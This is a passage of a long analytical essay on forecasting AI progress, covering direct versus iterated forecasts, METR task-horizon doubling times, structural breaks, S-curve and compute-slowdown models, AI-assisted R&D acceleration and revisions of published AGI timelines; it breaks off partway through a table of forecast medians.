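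Theorists tended to favour direct forecasts because simple autoregressions are unlikely to be exactly right. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested this view on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, beginning in 1979 for most series, and re-estimated every model each month using only earlier data. Their models used 4 or 12 past months ("lags"), or a number chosen by a statistical rule.

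The table shows the average ratio of the direct forecast's squared error to the iterated one's. Above 1, the iterated forecast was better.

| Series and lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
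| 35 price, wage and money series, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate than direct ones, and their advantage grew with the forecast distance. If flaws in the one-period models were compounding badly, one would expect that advantage to shrink. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that these models were close enough to the truth for precise estimation to matter more than robustness. Consistent with that explanation, when they split the test period in two, direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half, when there was more data to estimate from.

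Prices, wages and money were the exception. They depend on a long stretch of their own past, so a model with four lags was badly misspecified, and direct forecasts cut the squared error by 13% at twelve months. Giving the one-period model 12 lags removed that advantage. Improving the short-term model was therefore often enough to fix a bad long forecast, without building a separate long-term model.

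*Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, concludes from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better when samples are small and horizons long, while direct forecasts may do better when the model gets the dynamics wrong. AI forecasters have all three problems, but they have little choice of method. A seven-year record of AI capability is too short to contain two separate four-year periods, so anyone who forecasts four years ahead from it has to extend a pattern estimated over shorter periods.

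### Signs of a bad model

Some misspecified models give themselves away by how their errors change with distance. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive several limits that the best possible forecasts must respect under squared error:

- The average squared error can't fall as the forecast horizon grows. If it did, the forecaster could improve her short forecast by reusing her old long one.
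- The variance of the forecasts across targets can't rise with the horizon. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the average squared error, so if the error goes up, the forecasts must vary less. Distant forecasts of a stationary series should stay close to its average.
- The average squared revision can't shrink as the gap between the earlier and later forecast widens.
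- The variance of a revision can't exceed twice its covariance with the outcome. For each point by which the forecaster raises her forecast, the outcome must turn out at least half a point higher on average, or she would have done better to leave the forecast alone.

Their example is a series with a lag-1 correlation of 0.5 and a lag-2 correlation of 0.85, so each value resembles the one two periods earlier more than the one just before it. A first-order autoregression has a squared error of 0.75 one period ahead and, when iterated, 0.64 two periods ahead, which breaks the first limit. A direct two-period forecast has a squared error of only 0.28. Using the same model at both horizons therefore doesn't protect the forecaster if the model is wrong.

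These comparisons can mislead when the series changes. US economic growth became much less volatile around 1984, so a forecast made in 1982 for 1985 could easily have a smaller error than one made the same year for 1983. Patton and Timmermann therefore hold the target fixed and vary only the date of the forecast, comparing forecasts within a column of the grid rather than along a row. AI forecasters should do the same, since the series they forecast trend steeply upwards.

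The researchers applied the tests to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of GDP growth and two measures of inflation, using 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000 and horizons of up to five quarters. Their combined test rejected optimality for all three at the 5% level. For the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, whereas optimal forecasts would vary less. Poor forecasting may not fully explain these results, because central banks often assume a particular path for interest rates when they forecast, and that can distort the tests.

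Some of the tests can be run before the outcome is known, because they use the most recent forecast in its place. This makes them attractive for distant AI milestones, but they can only detect inconsistency, so a forecaster who made ideal predictions of an invented series unrelated to AI would pass.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

Most AI extrapolations are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a doubling. The forecaster needs two numbers, today's level and the slope, which is the number of doublings a year. Let a be the typical error in the level, in doublings, and b the typical error in the slope, in doublings a year. After h years the slope error has grown to hb. If the two errors are independent,

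variance of forecast error = a² + h²b²

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the level and the slope contribute equally to the error at six months. Before that, most of the error comes from the level, and afterwards most comes from the slope.

| Forecast horizon | Share of variance from slope | Typical error (doublings) | With level error halved | With slope error halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
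| 6 months | 50% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 year | 80% | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 4 years | 98% | 4.03 | 4.01 | 2.06 |

A forecaster who measures today's systems twice as precisely cuts her three-month error by more than a third but her four-year error by less than 1%. Halving the error in her estimate of the rate of progress does little at three months but almost halves her error at four years. So a forecaster who is better at measuring current systems can be more accurate at first, then fall behind one who is better at estimating long-run growth. If one unusually strong model makes a forecaster overestimate both current capabilities and the rate of progress, the two errors are no longer independent, and they reinforce each other.

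Even with a perfect level and slope, she would make errors because of shocks that haven't happened yet. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, include them in a model of technology costs. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks are permanent. Someone who estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead has a squared error proportional to

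τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from the misjudged slope. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data window. With five years of data and a four-year horizon, shocks contribute 4 and the slope error contributes 3.2, so the slope error matters a lot but doesn't dominate as it does in the table.

Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They forecast costs from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew as they forecast further ahead, roughly as the theory predicts, once they allowed for unusually good years tending to follow each other. Trends sometimes changed, but not so much or so often that forecasting became useless.

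This is encouraging for extrapolation, but the results probably make trend forecasts look more accurate than they would have been. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The formula also assumes that the underlying trend stays constant. Farmer and Lafond note that if it drifts, squared errors can grow even faster than τ². They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, which is a bad sign for AI forecasts, although none of their series measures AI capability.

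### Two doubling times

METR has published estimates of 89 and 196 days for the doubling time of AI task horizons, using different periods of data. These equal 4.1 and 1.9 doublings a year, so a slope error of one doubling a year is plausible. Suppose the best AI system has a 50% task horizon of 12 hours today.

| Time from now | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
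| 180 days | 49 hours (4.1 times today's) | 23 hours (1.9 times) | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 206 hours (17 times) | 44 hours (3.6 times) | 4.7 |
| 3 years | about 60,600 hours (5,050 times) | 577 hours (48 times) | 105 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, one three-year forecast is for tasks that would take a person 30 years, and the other is for tasks that would take 14 weeks.

Next year's result may not show which curve is right. Suppose METR measures 95 hours after a year, halfway between the two forecasts on the logarithmic scale. Each forecast is then wrong by 1.1 doublings. If today's value and next year's each have a measurement error of 0.5 doublings, the error in the change between them is about 0.7 doublings. Each forecast is then off by 1.6 standard errors, which isn't enough to reject either at the usual 5% level. After three years, a result halfway between the forecasts would be 4.7 standard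 errors from each, so any result would rule out at least one curve.

These measurement errors are illustrative, and the real ones may be larger, given METR's warning about values above 16 hours. A result near 206 or 44 hours within a year would be strong evidence against one of the curves. But the six-month forecasts differ by only about one doubling, which noise could easily hide.

The disagreement looks smaller when the forecasts are compared by date. The fast curve reaches a task horizon of 2,000 hours (a full working year) after 1.8 years, and the slow curve reaches it after four years. So forecasts of the task horizon that differ by a factor of 105 can be about two years apart on when a given horizon will be reached.

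### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects that progress recently sped up has to decide whether to estimate the slope from all the data or only from the recent part. A lasting change in the process behind a series is called a *structural break*. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all the data from before a break can be a mistake. Older data bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies, but they also make it less noisy.

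Suppose a forecaster has four quarterly readings of AI growth since a break. Each scatters around the true rate with a standard deviation of one doubling a year. If she adds n readings from before the break, when growth was slower by δ, and takes a plain average, the expected squared error of her estimate is

( nδ / (n + 4) )² + 1 / (n + 4)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise.

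| Older readings added | Error if growth rose by 0.5 doublings a year | Rose by 1 | Rose by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.31 |

She should use several old readings if the break was small, but none if it was two doublings a year. Pesaran and Timmermann prove a more general version of this result for regression models. Older data are more useful when the break was small, when the noise increased after it, and when little time has passed since.

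However, she doesn't know the size or date of the break. The researchers compared several methods in 5,000 simulations of each case. Large breaks were easy to date, and methods that estimated the date did well. Averaging forecasts from many windows, without dating the break, often worked better when the break was small. Calculating the ideal compromise between bias and noise usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because the calculation depends on poorly known quantities. Breaks near the end of the sample were hard to place. When a break occurred at observation 75 of 100, the average estimate was observation 62, even for large breaks. A forecaster looking for a recent acceleration in AI has the same difficulty.

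The reported results are for forecasts one period ahead. If the new growth rate lasts, they also apply to longer forecasts. The slope error is multiplied by the number of years, so the same window gives the best slope estimate at one year and at four. But the new rate may not last. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that after several breaks a series may return to its earlier behaviour, which would make old data useful again.

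Suppose AI progress runs at the fast rate of 4.1 doublings a year for one year, and its excess over the slow rate of 1.9 then halves each year. A forecaster who extended the 89-day doubling time from recent data alone would be exactly right after one year, but too high by a factor of seven after three years and 27 after four. One who used the 196-day doubling time would be too low by a factor of nearly five after one year and 18 after four. To be accurate at both one and four years, a forecaster would need a model in which the excess growth fades, or a combination of the two rates with weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast looks.

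## Has AI progress kept a constant rate?

Every common measure of AI capability rises over time, so none of them is a stationary series. Forecasters can still predict these measures at any horizon if the growth rate is stationary, meaning that it varies around a fixed average, because they can estimate that average from past data. If the rate changes permanently, forecasts based on the old average become less accurate the further ahead they extend. AI progress sped up around 2024 on the published measures. The evidence for a second acceleration since late 2025 is weaker and comes mostly from one company.

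### Four kinds of trend

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the best task horizon, so that each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to y. Four simple models of y can all look like a straight line for a while.

With a *fixed trend*, y follows a straight line apart from temporary deviations. An unusually strong AI model doesn't change the forecast for later years, because its successors fall back towards the line. A *random walk with drift*, which Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, also has a fixed average gain. But its shocks are permanent, so the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the forecast horizon.

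In a *trend with breaks*, the slope changes occasionally. A change next year affects every year after it, so the error variance h years ahead is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + h². Finally, the curve may *bend*. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. A forecast that extends the early rate will be too high, and once the curve is flat, its error grows each year by all the growth it predicted for that year.

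This table shows the typical error in doublings, with illustrative numbers that give every model the same error after one year.

| Kind of trend | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Trend with breaks | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

In the row with breaks, the slope has a one in four chance of changing each year, and a typical change is one doubling a year. The S-shaped curve has reached 14% of its ceiling, and the forecaster extends its early rate of two doublings a year. In every row she is assumed to know the past rate exactly, so real errors would be larger.

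The growth rate is stationary under a fixed trend or a random walk, but not under the other two cases in the table. A forecaster can't tell from one year of accurate forecasts which of the four cases applies.

### The acceleration around 2024

METR (2026) published revised task horizons in January 2026, and its estimate of their doubling time depends heavily on the year the data starts.

| Data starting in | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
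|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

If the rate had been constant, these estimates would differ only by noise. They probably understate the change, because the windows overlap and the 196-day figure includes the fast recent years. But choosing a starting year after seeing the data can make a break look sharper than it was, and the last row covers only about two years of AI models.

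Other measures also sped up at about that time. Epoch AI examined four, including the ECI, and found that several clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose about 15 points a year after that date, about 90% faster than before.

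An acceleration in AI progress is more convincing when it appears on several scales than on only one. Equal steps on an AI scale need not be equal improvements, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* warns, so steady progress can look like acceleration if each step starts to represent a smaller improvement. This is less likely to happen in the same year on several scales that were built separately.

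They may share a bias, however, because most of the benchmarks that cover enough years test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What one straight line leaves out

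Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind the ECI and used it to forecast. They modelled the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. An AI whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

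The best capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's measurements and obtained

task horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

which fits well, with an R² of 0.85. Extending the line by three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5, and a task horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

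The top of that interval is about 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the slope is enough to explain that ratio. The slope's interval is 0.22 units wide, which becomes 0.66 units over three years. Multiplying 0.66 by 3.69 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 11.4.

But the interval is based on a single slope for the whole period. If the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, as Epoch later estimated, the average slope fits neither the slower years before that date nor the faster ones after it, and the uncertainty about 2028 is greater than the interval shows. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and note that it doesn't account for what drives the trend, so a slowdown could make it wrong.

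### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

AI progress may have sped up again since the 2024 acceleration. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period falls almost entirely after Epoch's break, so this would be a further acceleration.

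According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, and includes models the company hasn't released.

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
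| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range across analyses matters more than the confidence interval. A figure of 1.1 means hardly any acceleration, so the result depends partly on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks.

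It is also hard to tell a faster rate from a single jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026, scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that if Anthropic trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power ("compute"), the jump could be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks in its internal index, which would inflate its models' scores.

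In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of the two, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. The distinction between a jump and a faster rate matters for long forecasts. On the AECI, the old trend was about 15 points a year and the new one is about 29. If that increase lasts, it adds 14 points to a forecast after one year and 56 after four, whereas a one-off jump of 10 points would add 10 to every later forecast.

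METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That counts against the suggestion that a bigger training run for Mythos explains the whole year's acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

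There is decent evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the size of the change is uncertain and a year is too short to show that it will last. The figure of 1.4 suggests a smaller change across the industry.

### Could the curve be levelling off?

A few months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, had argued that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the task horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year peaks, was 6 June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

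The comparison is less impressive than it looks. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the task horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every AI. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A prediction of twice the true horizon is then off by 160 minutes for an AI with a 160-minute horizon, but by only 4 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. Squaring the errors makes the first count 1,600 times as much, so a curve fitted this way mostly has to match the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

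Models released since then allow a better test. An S-shaped curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so with an inflection point in June 2025, the task horizon could at most double after that. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, is 3.6 hours. Even if the curve had already reached that level in June, its ceiling would be only about 7 hours.

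In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this estimate alone doesn't refute the S-shaped curve with its ceiling of 7 hours. But METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and together the two results make that ceiling very unlikely.

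Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, in which AI capability is the product of two technologies:

task horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-shaped curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to reach its own in June 2026. This forecasting model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

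The test here is less direct because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview arrived before July, but they were already ahead of the trend that the two forecasting models shared. Cotra calculated that the growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a task horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. A plateau also did not appear when predicted. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update still found exponential improvement in some capabilities.

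This weakens the two-part model's dates more than its reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that when capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve and mature one after another, growth is exponential at first, slows as each technology matures, and stops after the last. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on a supply of new technologies. Reasoning training was one, and it arrived around the time Epoch gives for the acceleration. Extending the trend to 2030 assumes that others of similar importance will follow, and the past trend doesn't guarantee that. Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

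### Slower growth in compute

Progress could also slow because companies can no longer increase their compute so quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to task horizons. Their argument has three steps:

- An AI's task horizon Y depends on "effective compute", which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A for better algorithms. They take this relation to be a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ.
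- Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. New ideas get harder to find, so in the long run A grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Call the ratio r.
- If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = γ (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the task horizon. To test the power law, the researchers compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training algorithms. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because the curves levelled off slightly at the top and the test covered only two families.

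They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and slow afterwards. In this forecast, a one-month task horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and has further to grow when the slowdown starts.

Such a slowdown would barely change forecasts for the next year or two, but it would delay a distant milestone by most of a decade. Assuming a constant rate is therefore riskiest in long-range forecasts, which are also the hardest to check.

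The proportional rule depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Whitfill and colleagues assume that task horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which conflicts with the acceleration in METR's later estimates. They also assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more compute. METR's claim that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute also fits the rule poorly, although faster growth in experimental compute could explain some of the speedup.

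### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam finds much shorter task horizons inside AI companies than METR's scale implies, and he claims that the gap is widening. He argues that OpenAI's real-world task horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes this to a selection effect, since benchmarks favour the least messy tasks.

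OpenAI's figures support him at high success rates but not at lower ones. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents complete without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

We can roughly estimate task horizons from these four numbers if we assume that success falls with task length along METR's original curve and use the midpoint of each group's range on a logarithmic scale.

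| Success rate | Task horizon in March | In October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% task horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run rate but slower than METR's rate since 2024. The 80% task horizon barely changed, and its October value is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The 80% row is especially uncertain because the calculation extends the curve to much shorter tasks than OpenAI reported on.

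One explanation is that length became less important to an agent's success. By October, doubling the length of a task reduced success by less than it had in March. The kind of work mattered a great deal, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An agent that reliably fails at one kind of work will have a low 80% task horizon even while it learns to do much longer tasks of other kinds.

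Changes in how people use agents could also hide progress. If researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents improve. Naam is right that exponential growth in METR's data doesn't establish growth at the same rate in real work. But seven months of data from one company aren't enough to establish a slower long-run rate, and OpenAI's 50% figures suggest that progress in real work may also be fast.

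### When the ruler changes

A growth rate can appear to change because researchers changed how they measure it. METR's January 2026 revision used more tasks and new software for running them. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. A trend that starts in 2019 therefore has to combine old and new measurements. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the revision probably didn't create the acceleration.

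Growth since 2024 is still faster after METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the task horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At 4.1 doublings a year, task horizons would have doubled about eight times in two years, so the correction reduces the growth rate since 2024 by roughly 5%.

The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. An AI that completes nearly all of them could have a task horizon of 10 hours or 60. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate and almost two years at the 196-day rate. The times for people are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable measurement, so METR relied on an expert's estimate.

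Their statistical critique also shows how measuring AI progress in human task time can distort its growth rate. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can move an AI's task horizon across that whole range. AI models crossed much of this range between 2023 and early 2025, so the 2024 acceleration might be an illusion.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest the opposite. They estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's published task horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved task horizons were. METR's original method had smoothed over the easy stretch because it assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. METR's curve measures ability well, even if some of the times on it are wrong.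 Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the curve grows exponentially.

Longer tasks could bring back the problem, because difficulty need not rise between 30 hours and 300 as it did between 30 minutes and 5 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a common argument that task horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks that take weeks should be able to manage tasks that take months. If so, the task horizon could rise sharply even if AI research kept improving the models at the same rate. A forecaster who took that rise as a sign of faster progress in general would be mistaken.

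METR's November 2026 update adds judgement-heavy tasks as well as longer ones. Newsroom America describes one in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, none of which staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If ability at these tasks grows at a different rate from other abilities, giving them more weight in an index will change its slope even when no underlying ability has changed pace. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a reason for caution in joining the old series to the new one. A safer comparison would run the same AI models on both sets of tasks and measure growth only from the differences between models.

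Two versions of the same index can show different trends. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and long tasks for agents, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes more from mathematics. If only one shows an acceleration, both could still be accurate, because AI might be improving faster at some things than at others.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Most technologies don't do research on themselves, which gives AI an unusual reason for its growth rate to change. Better AI can write code and run experiments, which helps produce still better AI. A simple model shows why this feedback can have very different effects. Let g be the growth rate of AI capability and G the part that comes from people and compute. Suppose AI's contribution to research adds k times the growth in capability. Then

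g = G + k g, so g = G / (1 − k)

With k = 0 there is no feedback. Growth is twice as fast with k = ½ and four times as fast with k = ¾, but in both cases the rate stays constant. If k reaches 1, no constant rate solves the equation, and growth keeps accelerating until something else limits it. An observed doubling of the growth rate could therefore mark a move to a new constant rate, or an early stage of a continuing rise if k is increasing as AI takes over more of the work.

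Measuring AI's contribution is difficult because the available numbers measure different things. In informal polls and interviews described by The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming the code is as good as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from economic models that a researcher's total output must have more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR's estimate of the growth in capability itself is also about a doubling.

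Faster coding is weak evidence about k, because a company can write much more code without improving its models in proportion. Experiments still need compute, and somebody has to choose the right ones.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, with substantial uncertainty. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, couldn't explain why it lasted. If growth rose to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, growth without that extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company said it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this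 because its tests were saturating.

METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. That supports taking faster growth seriously, but it doesn't show that k is close to 1, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. A forecaster should put some probability on further acceleration instead of confidently extending either the old rate or the new one.

### Deliberate slowdowns

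People can also slow AI down on purpose, and are more likely to if progress alarms them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

At 4.1 doublings a year, a complete halt of six months would make every later task horizon about a quarter as long as forecast and delay each milestone by six months. A trend line accounts for such a halt only if similar ones occurred in the past, so a forecast that extends the line is conditional on no new slowdown.

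A decision-maker also needs the unconditional forecast, which can differ considerably from the conditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a fast and a slow world. Without a slowdown, AC has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. A slowdown would halve either chance. If she assumes no slowdown in either world, her forecast is 50%. If a slowdown has a 30% chance in both worlds, her unconditional forecast is 42.5%. If its chance is 50% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, the average chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but her unconditional forecast falls to 39.5%, because slowdowns are then more likely in the fast world, where they reduce the chance of AC by the end of 2030 the most.

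Conditional forecasts are also easy to excuse after the fact. If progress falls short, a forecaster can always point to some delay and say that the condition failed. She should state in advance how long a halt must last, how many companies it must affect, and whether delayed releases count. A company that keeps training but stops releasing models will seem to stall in any public index. The index will then jump when the company releases its next model, even though its internal progress never changed pace.

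## How have published AI timelines been revised?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project, have published enough dated forecasts for outsiders to track their revisions. Over several years, both moved their dates for advanced AI earlier by decades. Both then moved them about three and a half years later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

### Two records for AGI

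Kokotajlo and Lifland now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in which Lifland collected the pair's past statements.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Basis or stated cause |
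|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded, though he had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work; slower gains from pretraining |
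| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None recorded |

| Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Basis or stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Suspicion that people in AI favour short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Unexpectedly fast progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
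| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
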